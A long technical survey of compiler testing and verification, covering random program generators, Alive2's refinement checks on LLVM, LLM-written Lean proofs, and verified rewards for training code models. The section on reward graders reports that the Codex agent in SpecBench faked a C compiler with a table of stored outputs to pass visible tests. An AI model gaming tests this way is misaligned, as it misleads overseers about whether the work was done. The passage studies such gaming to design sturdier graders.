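Some bugs appear in 1% of test programs and others in one program per million, so failures from common bugs can make the rare ones hard to find. To group miscompilations by bug, the test system recompiles each failing program while leaving out individual optimization steps. If leaving out a step makes the wrong result disappear, the system labels the bug with that step. The label is imperfect because the omitted step may have been correct and only created the conditions for a later step to fail.

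### Newer generators

The first YARPGen had only experimental support for loops. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a new version that concentrates on loops and has found 122 bugs. An earlier count of 120 in *YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2022) included 61 in GCC, 27 in LLVM, 28 in two Intel compilers for parallel programs, and two in Alive2, a tool that checks whether LLVM's optimizations are correct. About 40% of the 120 bugs produced wrong code.

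Compiler makers use these generators too. Stannard (2024), in *Practical fuzzing for C/C++ compilers*, describes testing at the chip designer Arm with Csmith, YARPGen and a third generator. He gives miscompilations priority over crashes and focuses on areas where he expects bugs, such as the rules for passing arguments between functions and support for new processors. By comparing compilers, he also avoids having to program the expected behavior a second time. The 2025 paper on *Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* presents a method that changes a program into an equivalent one, as Orion does, and chooses the changes to target particular optimizations, as YARPGen's policies do.

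A language model can also write test programs, and these might resemble human code more closely than Csmith's do. But a model's programs may contain undefined behavior, so a tester would have to check each one before trusting a divergence. Generation time is another obstacle. In a day of testing GCC and LLVM, YARPGen used about 5% of the processor time to write programs, and the compilers used nearly all the rest. Having a model write every program could easily reverse those proportions. It would take less compute to have the model write a generator once, as DIFUZZI does for ordinary functions, or suggest seed programs for a tool like Orion to vary. The generator would still need safety rules like Csmith's or YARPGen's.

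### Whether these bugs affect real programs

People who work on compilers disagree about how much the bugs found with randomly generated programs matter. Marcozzi and colleagues report that this issue often comes up at talks on compiler fuzzing. Some people regard any miscompilation as serious because it can silently break a correct program. Others doubt that bugs triggered by artificial code are worth fixing in a mature compiler, since ordinary testing and heavy use should already have exposed the serious ones. Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020) supports this doubt by arguing that generated code differs greatly from what people write, so it exercises parts of the compiler that human code seldom reaches.

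Some of the bugs also turned up in real programs. Application developers independently reported at least eight of the miscompilations that Yang and colleagues had found. People working on Chromium, LibreOffice, SQLite and other projects independently reported about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found, but only one of the GCC bugs it found was reported this way. One of the bugs that Orion found also broke the video player MPlayer.

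Such cases show that some bugs matter, but not how many. Marcozzi and colleagues therefore took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had fixed. They compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system, about ten million lines of code, with the compiler from just before and just after each fix. They checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code, whether the resulting machine code differed, and whether the package's own tests then gave different results. For comparison, the sample included bugs that users had reported and bugs found with Alive, a tool for proving small optimizations correct. Orange, in the table below, is a family of generators that specialize in arithmetic.

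| How the bugs were found | Bugs | Bugs that changed any package's machine code | Package builds changed | Packages with a test failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 10 | 7 | 10% | 0 |
| Orion and its successors | 10 | 4 | 5% | 1 |
| Orange | 5 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| YARPGen | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| User reports | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

For each of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs, the compiler reached the faulty code while compiling at least one package, and 12 of the bugs changed some machine code. Only one caused a test to fail, in the command shell zsh. In a separate run on SQLite, which has far more thorough tests, another fuzzer-found bug caused one failure, but the miscompiled code was in the test program, not SQLite itself.

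Changes in machine code were often harmless. When developers fix an optimization, they tend to cautiously disable some valid rewrites along with the faulty ones, so correct output changes too. Marcozzi and colleagues examined all 52 functions affected by one bug found by Csmith and thought none could fail when run. Other changes could cause a failure only under very specific conditions.

These results support the skeptics' view that a given miscompilation bug in a mature compiler will rarely break a given application. They do not support the idea that fuzzers find less important bugs than users do, since the user-reported bugs changed fewer packages and caused no more test failures. However, every user-reported bug had already broken at least one real program, and the study measured only the effects on other programs. The comparison is also rough because the sample included only ten user-reported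 bugs. Package tests can miss wrong results, and the study did not cover whether a miscompilation made a program less secure.

The severity LLVM's developers had assigned to a bug did not predict its effects. The four bugs they had marked as blocking a release changed 0.8% of package builds, while the eight with the lowest rating changed 3%. A project therefore has little information for deciding which compiler bugs to fix first.

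Compiler bugs that affect applications take much less work to deal with if a fuzzer finds them first. Livinskii and colleagues point out that even experienced developers struggle to trace a fault in a large application back to the compiler, and that extracting a small example from an application like Chromium is laborious. With YARPGen, the compiler's developers receive a program that has already been reduced, with instructions for reproducing the failure.

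## Proving a rewrite correct with Alive2

A random test program reveals a faulty optimization only if it happens to use values on which the optimization is wrong. When LLVM shortened "x is 0 or x is below −3" to "x is below −3", the two conditions disagreed only when x was 0. An SMT solver can search for such a value directly. Given the formula "there is an x for which the two conditions differ", it either finds such an x or proves that none exists, in which case the rewrite is correct for every x.

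A proof adds little for `div10`, because a computer can try every input. Many rewrites take two or more 32-bit arguments, which have too many combinations to try, and random tests can only put an upper bound on how often such a rewrite is wrong. A proof rules out all wrong results if its assumptions hold.

### Checking one compilation at a time

CompCert's developers proved most of their compiler correct once, for every program it compiles. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, consider such a proof still impractical for LLVM, which has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of contributors. In translation validation, a less ambitious approach, a validator compares the code before and after one run of an optimizer to check that the program's meaning was preserved. The optimizer doesn't have to be proved correct, but every run needs a new check.

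The term "translation validation" comes from *Translation Validation* (1998), by Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman. George Necula applied the idea to an optimizing compiler in 2000. Early validators could handle only optimizations that left a program's branches and loops in place. Later ones accepted hints from the compiler about what it had done. The validator checked these hints too, so a wrong hint could not make it accept a wrong compilation, but developers had to change the compiler to produce the hints.

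Alive, from 2015, used an SMT solver to verify LLVM's peephole rewrites, which replace a few instructions with a more efficient sequence. Its successor, Alive2, handles any optimization that stays within one function, and it needs neither hints nor changes to LLVM. It reads two functions in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the source function (the code before the optimization) and the target function (the code after it).

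### Refinement

If both functions always return a single well-defined result, the target is correct when

tgt(i) = src(i) for every input i.

Some functions have several permitted results. C, for instance, lets a compiler evaluate a function's arguments in any order, and the compiled code only has to follow one of the permitted orders. Refinement therefore compares sets of behaviors:

behaviors of tgt on i ⊆ behaviors of src on i, for every input i.

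The optimizer may remove some of the source's possible behaviors but may not add any. If the source has undefined behavior on some input, the target may do anything on that input.

Immediate undefined behavior, one of two kinds in LLVM, covers operations that stop most processors, such as dividing by zero. The compiler must not move such an operation earlier in the program, because the original program might never have reached it.

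Intel and ARM chips can both shift a 32-bit number by 40 places without stopping, but they give different results. In LLVM, the result of this shift is poison, a special value that marks a result as meaningless. Any arithmetic on poison also gives poison. A program can compute poison and ignore it without harm, so the compiler may place a shift before the check that determines whether the program needs the result. But branching on poison is immediate undefined behavior.

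With poison included, the target refines the source if the following holds for every input:

- If the source has immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value, including poison, but must not have immediate undefined behavior.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value.

### Why equality is the wrong test

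LLVM's instruction `select x, y, false` returns y if x is true, and false otherwise. The instruction `and x, y` returns true if both are true. The two agree for ordinary values of x and y, and LLVM used to replace the `select` with the `and`. Lopes and colleagues found that this replacement is wrong if y can be poison.

| x | y | `select x, y, false` | `and x, y` |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false or true | false | false |
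| true | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | poison | false | poison |
| true | poison | poison | poison |
| poison | anything | poison | poison |

The fourth row can come from an ordinary C condition such as `s < 32 && (1u << s) == m`. When `s` is 40, the left half is false, so C never evaluates the right half. LLVM may compute the shift anyway, which gives poison. The `select` still returns false, but the `and` returns poison. If the program then branches on that result, the rewrite has introduced undefined behavior into a correct C program.

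A refinement check rejects the faulty rewrite from `select` to `and` and accepts the reverse, which is valid because it only replaces poison with false. An equality check gets one of the two wrong. If it covers only ordinary values, it accepts the faulty rewrite. If it also covers poison and requires identical results, it rejects both.

Replacing `select` with `and` is still possible in some cases. LLVM's manual on undefined behavior gives the example of `select c, d, false`, where c tests whether x is greater than y and d tests whether x is nonzero. If d is poison, x must be poison, so c is also poison and the fourth row of the table cannot occur.

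### Undef values

LLVM has another special value, undef, which mostly comes from reading uninitialized memory. Undef stands for any value of its type, and each use may take a different one. If y is undef, `y + y` can be odd, because the first y may be 1 and the second 0. Shifting y left by one place also doubles it but uses y only once, so the result is always even. The optimizer may therefore replace the addition with the shift, but, as *Alive2 Part 3* explains, it may not generally do the reverse.

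The `freeze` instruction turns undef or poison into an arbitrary ordinary value that stays the same at every use. LLVM's manual arranges all these values in order:

immediate undefined behavior > poison > undef > frozen value > ordinary value.

An optimization may replace a result with one further to the right, but not with one further to the left.

A 32-bit argument has at least 2^32 + 2 possible values, the ordinary numbers plus undef and poison. The true number is far larger because some bits can be undef while others are fixed. Alive2 leaves out these partly undefined arguments to keep its formulas manageable, and Lopes and colleagues believe this omission hides few bugs.

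### Asking for a counterexample

To check a rewrite, Alive2 goes through these steps:

1. It translates both functions into formulas. Each value becomes a pair consisting of its bits and a yes-or-no flag for poison.
2. It writes down the refinement condition: for every input, the source could have produced whatever the target produces.
3. It negates the condition: for some input, the target can produce something that the source cannot.
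4. It gives the negated condition to Z3, an SMT solver. If Z3 finds values that satisfy it, those values are a counterexample. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the target refines the source.

Alive2 splits the proof into several smaller checks and runs them in turn. They include whether the target can have immediate undefined behavior when the source does not, whether it can return poison when the source does not, and whether two ordinary results can differ. The smaller checks are easier for the solver, and the user can see what is wrong from which one fails.

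The replacement of `select` by `and` fails on the question about poison. Let p_x and p_y be the poison flags of x and y. The `select` is poison if

p_x or (x and p_y),

and the `and` is poison if

p_x or p_y.

The solver therefore looks for values that satisfy

(p_x or p_y) and not (p_x or (x and p_y)).

The second half requires p_x to be false. The first half then requires p_y to be true. Since p_y is true, the second half also requires x to be false. The only solution is that x is false and y is poison, which is the fourth row of the table.

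### Dividing by ten as source and target

The fast path for division by ten, with the faulty guard "n below 300,000", looks like this in LLVM's IR:

```
define i32 @src(i32 %n) {
  %q = udiv i32 %n, 10
  ret i32 %q
}

define i32 @tgt(i32 %n) {
  %guard   = icmp ult i32 %n, 300000
  %wide    = zext i32 %n to i64
  %product = mul i64 %wide, 52429
  %shifted = lshr i64 %product, 19
  %fast    = trunc i64 %shifted to i32
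  %general = udiv i32 %n, 10
  %r = select i1 %guard, i32 %fast, i32 %general
  ret i32 %r
}
```

The source divides with `udiv` (unsigned division). The target compares n with the limit (`icmp ult`), widens n to 64 bits (`zext`), multiplies, shifts right by 19 bits (`lshr`) and truncates the result to 32 bits (`trunc`). It computes both paths before selecting one, so it would save no time, but it returns the same results as the C function and fits into a single formula.

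If n is an ordinary number, neither function has undefined behavior, and the only remaining question is whether the results can differ. When n is 300,000 or more, both functions compute `n / 10`. The negated condition is therefore

n < 300,000 and (n × 52,429) >> 19 ≠ n / 10.

The number 262,149 satisfies the condition. It is below 300,000, and 262,149 × 52,429 is 13,744,209,921, which is 1 more than 26,215 × 2^19, so the shift gives 26,215 while the division gives 26,214. A solver could return this number or any other input where the two results differ. With the guard at 262,144, no number satisfies the condition, because the fast path is correct for every input below that limit.

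Even with the correct guard, this target does not refine the source if n may be undef. The target uses n more than once, and n may have a different value at each use. If n is 0 in the comparison and 4,294,967,295 in the multiplication, the target returns the fast path's result, 429,498,367. The source can never return more than 429,496,729, because it divides a 32-bit number by 10. Freezing n at the start of the target and using the frozen value throughout fixes this. Running both versions on every 32-bit number would not have revealed the problem, because undef is not one of those numbers.

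### What Alive2 found in LLVM

LLVM's test suite contains about 36,000 small functions that test optimizations on the IR. Each test compares the optimizer's output with the text a developer expected. If the developer expected a wrong result, the test passes when the optimizer produces it. Lopes and colleagues kept the inputs but replaced the text comparison with Alive2, which checks whether the output refines the original function. A complete run took about two and a half hours on an eight-core workstation.

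Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, although developers run these tests constantly and they seldom fail. Fifteen of the reports came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail by design when an outside tool is involved. Of the other 106, 43 were optimizations that are wrong if an input or a constant is undef, and 18 introduced a branch on undef or poison. Another 17 involved memory, and only four were simple arithmetic mistakes.

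Lopes and colleagues traced the causes and reported 47 bugs to LLVM's developers, leaving out those the developers already knew about. The developers had fixed 28 of the 47 by the time the paper appeared, seven of them with patches from the Alive2 team.

One of the bugs came from adding four 8-bit numbers a, b, c and d in a different order. The original code added them from left to right, and the optimized code computed a + c and b + d in parallel and then added the two sums. Each addition carried a flag that makes the result poison if the signed addition overflows. For 100, −100, 100 and −100, the left-to-right totals are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit into 8 bits. In the new order, a + c is 200, which is more than the signed 8-bit maximum of 127, so the result is poison. Removing the flag from the new code fixed the bug, because wrapping additions give the same sum in any order.

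Other violations exposed gaps in LLVM's specification, which did not clearly state what `select` does with poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules and found that different parts of the compiler followed different ones, which had caused it to generate wrong code. LLVM's developers had to agree on one rule before they could fix this. The Alive2 team contributed to eight changes in the specification.

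The Alive2 team could also be mistaken about the rules. It reported some optimizations that rearrange vectors (short lists of numbers that a processor handles together) as incorrect because it thought poison should spread in a certain case. LLVM's developers discussed the reports and decided it should not. A counterexample from Alive2 therefore needs to be sorted by cause, like any other divergence, because the fault may be in the optimization, the specification or Alive2's version of the specification.

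Lopes and colleagues also tested whether Alive2 misses bugs. They picked 36 publicly reported LLVM bugs at random, and Alive2 detected 29. One of the seven it missed involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop. The other five depended on a function call changing a local variable of its caller, which Alive2 assumed cannot happen. When the team rewrote the seven tests to avoid these obstacles, Alive2 detected six of the bugs and ran for an hour on the seventh without reaching a verdict.

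### How far the proofs reach

Alive2 performs much worse on whole applications than on small tests. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs at `-O3` and compared each function before and after the optimizations, allowing one minute per solver query. In SQLite, the largest program, about 12,200 function pairs differed and needed checking.

| Outcome for SQLite | Pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 2,314 |
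| Refinement violated | 38 |
| Solver ran out of time | 2,102 |
| Solver ran out of memory | 100 |
| Code used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved about 19% of the pairs correct. It could not check 62% of the pairs because they used features it doesn't support, such as function pointers. It reached a verdict on about half of the pairs it supported. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5% across the five programs. Most of the violations in these programs came from replacing `select` with `and`.

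An undecided pair is not evidence of a bug. To avoid false alarms, where it can, Alive2 models an unsupported operation as an unknown function that might do anything. If a counterexample depends on that function, Alive2 lists the unsupported operation instead of reporting a violation.

Alive2's proofs about loops are limited even when it supports all the code. It copies the loop body a fixed number of times and considers only runs that finish within that many iterations. With 64 copies, a proof about the loop that divides by repeatedly subtracting ten covers n only up to about 640. More copies make the formulas larger, and in LLVM's own tests Alive2 could prove fewer functions correct as the number of copies rose, because the solver ran out of time or memory.

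Alive2 also checks one function at a time. If every function refines its original, the whole program does too, but only if each optimization stayed within a single function. Copying a small function into its caller is outside Alive2's scope. The proof covers only the IR, so it would miss a mistake in turning the IR into machine code.

Every proof also relies on Z3. If Z3 wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, Alive2 accepts a faulty rewrite. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found 13 bugs in Z3, of which six produced wrong answers, six caused crashes and one made Z3 exceed a time limit. Z3's developers and the Alive2 team have fixed all but one. Alive2's own code, about 23,000 lines, can also be wrong, and YARPGen found two bugs in it.

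### Undefined values in 2026

LLVM's developers plan to remove undef altogether. The LLVM manual marks it as deprecated and permits it only for reads of uninitialized memory. By December 2025, an automatic reviewer was warning developers whose changes added new uses (LLVM, 2025). *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers eliminated 58% of the uses of undef in LLVM's code in the five years between versions 10 and 21.

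Most of the remaining uses of undef come from uninitialized memory, and C's bit-fields are an example of why undef is hard to replace there. A C program can pack several small fields into one 32-bit word. To set the first field, the compiled code loads the whole word, changes a few bits and stores the word again. On the first write, the word is uninitialized. With undef, the new bits become definite and the others stay undefined. If uninitialized memory held poison instead, the whole word would be poison, including the field the program had just set.

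Lobo and colleagues propose a raw-memory type that records poison separately for each bit, and a form of load that freezes only the poisoned bits. They added both to a version of LLVM 21 and measured little effect on compile time or the speed of the compiled programs.

At the time of the paper, Alive2 found 136 miscompilations in LLVM's test suite. Twenty-five of these optimizations are wrong only for undef inputs, so they would become correct if undef no longer existed. Likewise, the `div10` target with the correct guard would no longer need its `freeze`. Alive2 had earlier reported 121 violations, but the test suite and Alive2 have both changed since then, so the increase does not mean that LLVM has become worse.

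Undefined behavior in the tests hides an unknown number of further bugs. According to *Please don't use undef in tests (part 2)*, a post on LLVM's forum, about a third of the tests contain it, so Alive2 cannot tell whether the optimizations they exercise are correct. If the source function has immediate undefined behavior on every input, any target refines it, and the check passes whatever the optimizer did. This often happens because a test writer used undef or poison as a placeholder, for example for a divisor whose value didn't matter. The manual recommends adding an extra argument to the function instead.

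### Proofs written by a language model

An SMT solver has particular trouble with multiplication and division because it breaks them down into operations on single bits, which obscures their algebraic properties. For example, Alive2 could not prove within two hours that, for 32-bit numbers x and y, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x, even though this follows directly from what division means. Alive2 also has to check each width separately, so a proof for 32 bits does not cover 64.

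A proof assistant such as Lean avoids both problems. A person writes the proof, using general facts about arithmetic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Writing such proofs by hand takes far too long for everyday compiler work. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, which uses the language model GPT-5.5 to write the proofs.

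Trivet works on a proof and a refutation at the same time. For the proof, an ordinary program first splits the problem into cases according to where poison or immediate undefined behavior can arise, and settles the routine cases itself. The model fills the remaining gaps, typically by proving that two expressions are equal and that the target introduces no new overflow. If Lean rejects the attempt, the model receives the error messages and tries again. For the refutation, the model only suggests concrete inputs, and a program turns them into a proof that refinement fails. Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts either.

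The model could also get a proof accepted by changing the claim to an easier one. Trivet therefore requires that the two functions and the theorem stay unchanged, that the proof has no gaps, and that it uses only Lean's standard axioms. Under such rules, nobody has to trust the proof's author, even if a coding agent supplies both the program and the proof.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites based on LLVM's development history, 74 valid and 74 invalid. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. Half of the 148 rewrites covered every width at once, which Alive2 cannot handle. The two tools compare as follows on the loop-free rewrites with a fixed width.

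| Loop-free, fixed width | Number | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, chosen as easy for Alive2 | 15 | 15 proved | 15 proved |
| Valid, chosen as hard for Alive2 | 15 | 15 proved | 5 proved |
| Invalid | 30 | 30 refuted | 29 refuted |

Liao and colleagues chose half of this sample from rewrites that Alive2 could not settle within ten seconds, so the totals understate how well Alive2 does on typical rewrites. On the easy valid rewrites, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes. It makes sense to try Alive2 first and turn to Trivet when it times out or the rule has to hold for every width.

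Without Trivet's preparation of the cases, the model had to write complete proofs from scratch and solved 26 fewer of the 148 problems. On the valid loop-free rewrites that it could solve either way, a proof cost an average of $13.23 without the preparation and $1.47 with it.

Trivet can also prove statements about loops of any length, by induction. One of its examples replaces a loop that divides by repeated subtraction with a single division. For a divisor of ten, the loop starts with x = n and q = 0, and each pass subtracts 10 from x and adds 1 to q. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

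q + ⌊x/10⌋ = ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It holds at the start, because q is 0 and x is n. Each pass raises q by one and lowers ⌊x/10⌋ by one, so the sum does not change. When x falls below 10, ⌊x/10⌋ is 0 and q equals ⌊n/10⌋. This covers every n, while Alive2 would need hundreds of millions of copies of the loop body to reach the largest 32-bit numbers.

Trivet settled all but one rewrite, which used the product x × n in place of a loop that adds x to a total n times. This is wrong if x is poison and n is 0, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the product is poison. It is the same kind of mistake as replacing `select` with `and`, and the model did not find it in five attempts.

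So far Trivet covers only integer instructions and one simple form of loop, and it does not model undef. It also relies on a description of LLVM's instructions in Lean. If that description is wrong, Lean's kernel will still accept a proof that is correct for the description, but the proof may not hold for LLVM.

### From one example to a general rule

Most peephole rewrites begin with a single example that somebody noticed in compiled code. LLVM's developers then look for the general rule behind it, and a rule that is too general produces wrong code. For instance, a compiler can replace

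((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57

with (x & 94) ⊕ 53, where & and ⊕ are the bitwise operations "and" and "exclusive or". The general rule replaces ((x ⊕ C1) & C2) ⊕ C3 with (x & C2) ⊕ C4, provided that C4 = (C1 & C2) ⊕ C3. Here 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu et al., 2026) describes LPG, which uses a language model to turn specific peephole optimizations into general rules. The model first replaces the constants with symbols and adds the conditions they must meet. LPG then tries to replace parts of the expression with arbitrary values, weaken the conditions and extend the rule to other widths. Alive2 checks each candidate, and a separate tool estimates whether the new code is more efficient. In the first stage, the model can use Alive2's counterexamples to correct its proposal. Alive2's verdict could also serve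 as a reward in training.

LPG found a verified general rule for 90 of 102 rewrites from LLVM's issue tracker. Of the 81 that involve only integers, it solved 74, compared with 35 for Hydra, an earlier tool that searches systematically through possible rules. LPG solved all 35 of those as well, and its rule was strictly more general than Hydra's in 22 of them and strictly less general in two.

One of the 22 started from the fact that 16 & (2 << x) is nonzero only if x is 3, because shifting 2 left by three places gives 16. Hydra's rule allows other pairs of powers of two, but only if one is eight times the other, so x still has to be 3. LPG's rule covers any two powers of two and calculates x from the positions of their bits.

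Of the 102 rewrites, 62 came from issues reported after the model's training data ended, and LPG generalized 54 of those, so memorization is unlikely to explain these results. The choice of model also mattered. On the same 62, a large Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering succeeded 53 times, while a version without that step succeeded 33 times. LPG failed more often on floating-point rewrites (4 of 16) than on integer ones (7 of 81), partly because of subtleties such as the difference between zero and minus zero.

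"Verified" has a narrower meaning for LPG than for Trivet. When LPG extends a rule to other widths, it checks each width separately, up to 64 bits. If Alive2 runs out of time on a candidate, LPG halves the widths and tries again. A proof for narrow numbers may not hold for wide ones. For example, the fast path of `div10` without its guard is correct for every 16-bit number but not for every 32-bit one. A tool like Trivet could prove LPG's rules for all widths.

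## Using a reference comparison as the reward in coding environments

A coding environment's grader can compare a submitted program with a reference implementation and base the reward on the result. If the task is to speed up an existing function, the old function can serve as the reference.

### Agreement first, then speed

The grader repeats these steps for every attempt:

1. It generates inputs from a new random seed.
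2. It runs the submitted program and the reference on each input, in separate processes, and compares the results.
3. If any result differs, the reward is zero.
4. If all results agree, it times both programs and gives a higher reward for a larger speedup.

The grader must reward speed only when the program's outputs match the reference's. Otherwise, a program that returns 0 for every input would earn points for being faster than any correct division routine. Rewarding agreement alone doesn't work either, because a copy of the reference agrees on every input without being any faster.

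If the grader draws new inputs for each attempt, the scores depend partly on luck, because one attempt may get harder inputs than another. This matters for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The grader can avoid the problem by using the same inputs for every attempt in a group and drawing new ones for the next group.

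### Why a fixed list of tests is weaker

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent could see and run tests that checked features one at a time. A hidden set of tests checked the same features in combination.

Given the task of writing a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted identifies the source file, looks up the stored output and produces code that prints it, without compiling the source. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

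Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run picked the table over this compiler because it selected candidates by their visible score. SpecBench involved no training, but reinforcement learning on that score would also favor the table over the compiler.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, but a gap like this may only mean that the combinations were harder to program. Showing the agents more tests, including combinations,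 reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for the SQL database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

An earlier study that the paper reprints measured overfitting to a fixed list more directly. Agents optimized programs for problems such as scheduling and packing, and could see their scores on a limited set of cases. In 46.8% of the optimizations, the visible score improved but the score on the full hidden set did not.

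New inputs defeat a table of stored answers if there are enough possible inputs. Suppose the grader draws uniformly from D inputs, and the program has stored the right answers for K of them. On any other input it guesses, and is right with probability g. It passes one test with probability

s = K/D + (1 − K/D) × g

and N tests with probability s^N.

For division of a 32-bit number by 10, D is 4,294,967,296, and g is practically zero because a guessed quotient is almost never right. A table of a million answers covers 0.023% of the inputs, so the program has a 0.023% chance of passing one test and about a one in 18 million chance of passing two. For a 50% chance of passing a thousand tests, the table would have to hold 99.93% of all the answers, which would take about 17 gigabytes, so writing a correct division is much easier.

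Guessing works better when a function has few possible results. If the right answer is "no" for 99% of the generated inputs, a program that always answers "no" has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests. The generator should therefore produce inputs for both answers about equally often. It also needs to produce many different inputs. If it only picks from a list of 50 special values, a program can pass with a table of 50 answers, however large the data type is.

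New inputs don't reliably expose rare divergences. A grader that ran a thousand tests on uniformly drawn inputs would nearly always reward a version of `div10` that has the faulty guard "n below 300,000", so its generator also has to sample around guards and type limits.

### EvalPlus and longer test lists

Reference comparison was used earlier to extend fixed lists of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A language model and a program that mutates existing inputs generate the new inputs, and a reference solution provides the expected results.

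HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). The extended version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem and exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests. A version 47 times smaller was about as effective, so much of the addition was redundant.

Researchers later extended a second set of Python problems, MBPP, in the same way. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses both extended sets, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still used HumanEval+ in September 2026. For training, these sets have the same weakness as any fixed list. The EvalPlus paper also suggested adding formal methods such as translation validation, which later work built into the reward.

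### Alive2 as the grader

A grader that uses Alive2 doesn't need to generate test inputs, because a proof covers every input. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to optimize functions in LLVM's IR. The model rewrites each unoptimized function in full, and Alive2 checks the result against the original.

The first stages of training also used the output of `instcombine`, the part of LLVM that performs peephole rewrites, as a model answer. The basic reward was

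r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it is identical to `instcombine`'s output. Otherwise each is 0. b measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the answer's text resembles that output.

A well-formed answer without a proof earns 1 + b, which stays below 2 because b reaches 1 only for identical text. An answer with a proof earns at least 2, so proved code always earns more than code that only looks right. The b term still gives the model something to learn from when none of its attempts is correct.

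Even so, training the original model with this reward often failed, because Alive2 proved too few of its attempts correct. Before using the reward, Fang and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples that combined its failed attempts with Alive2's error messages and the correct code.

The last stage rewarded speed and dropped the comparison with `instcombine`'s text. Let u be the speedup, the estimated running time of the original divided by that of the new version. The reward is 0 if Alive2 finds no proof or u is at most 1. Otherwise it is

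(min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1)))^γ.

U is the speedup that earns the full reward, and the exponent γ, which is greater than 1, makes large speedups worth disproportionately more. For example, if U were 3 and γ were 2, a speedup of 2 would earn 0.25 and a speedup of 3 or more would earn 1. A copy of the input has a speedup of 1 and earns nothing.

Before training, Alive2 proved 73.2% of the model's answers correct, but 56.8% of all answers were copies of the input. After training, Alive2 proved 89.9% of its answers correct on 4,386 test functions, and only 1.5% were copies. When an answer has no proof, the system can keep the original function, so the program misses a possible speedup but stays correct.

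The new code was an estimated 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. The model beat `instcombine` on 20.1% of the functions and lost on 22.6%. Choosing the faster version of each function gave a 17% improvement over `instcombine` alone. These speeds come from adding up LLVM's estimated cost of each instruction. Such estimates have no timing noise but ignore how processors overlap instructions.

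Fang and colleagues measured the 90% success rate only on functions for which Alive2 could prove `instcombine`'s own output correct, and they left out long functions.

Tests can grade code that Alive2 cannot handle. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to improve assembly code from GCC, rewarding it for passing tests and for speed. The model's programs passed the tests 96.0% of the time and ran 1.47 times as fast as GCC's `-O3` code on average. The pass rate is not comparable with LLM-VeriOpt's 90%, because a program can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong. Researchers may also choose tests over Alive2 for practical reasons. *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks* (Deo, Campanoni and McMichen, 2026) checked rewritten loops by differential testing, though earlier work had used Alive2.

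A project can also keep Alive2 out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished code. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) did this in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, with a model trained on the output of an existing optimizer, Wyvern. They observed no wrong results in the accepted code, but only 9.8% of the test programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's versions. This was a different optimization from LLM-VeriOpt's, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

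### Combining correctness with measured speed

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. They used human contestants' many submitted solutions instead of one trusted reference.

For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and each generator produced 15 candidate tests. Chambon and colleagues kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on the output. This gave them 430,215 new tests of correctness and 352,740 tests with larger inputs for measuring speed. They stored the tests instead of drawing new ones for each attempt, but kept them hidden from the model attempting the problems.

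They then tried several ways of combining correctness and speed. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion parameters. In the rows with a speed reward, "fast" means ranking among the fastest 30% of human solutions.

| Reward during training | Correct solutions | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness only, with the new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
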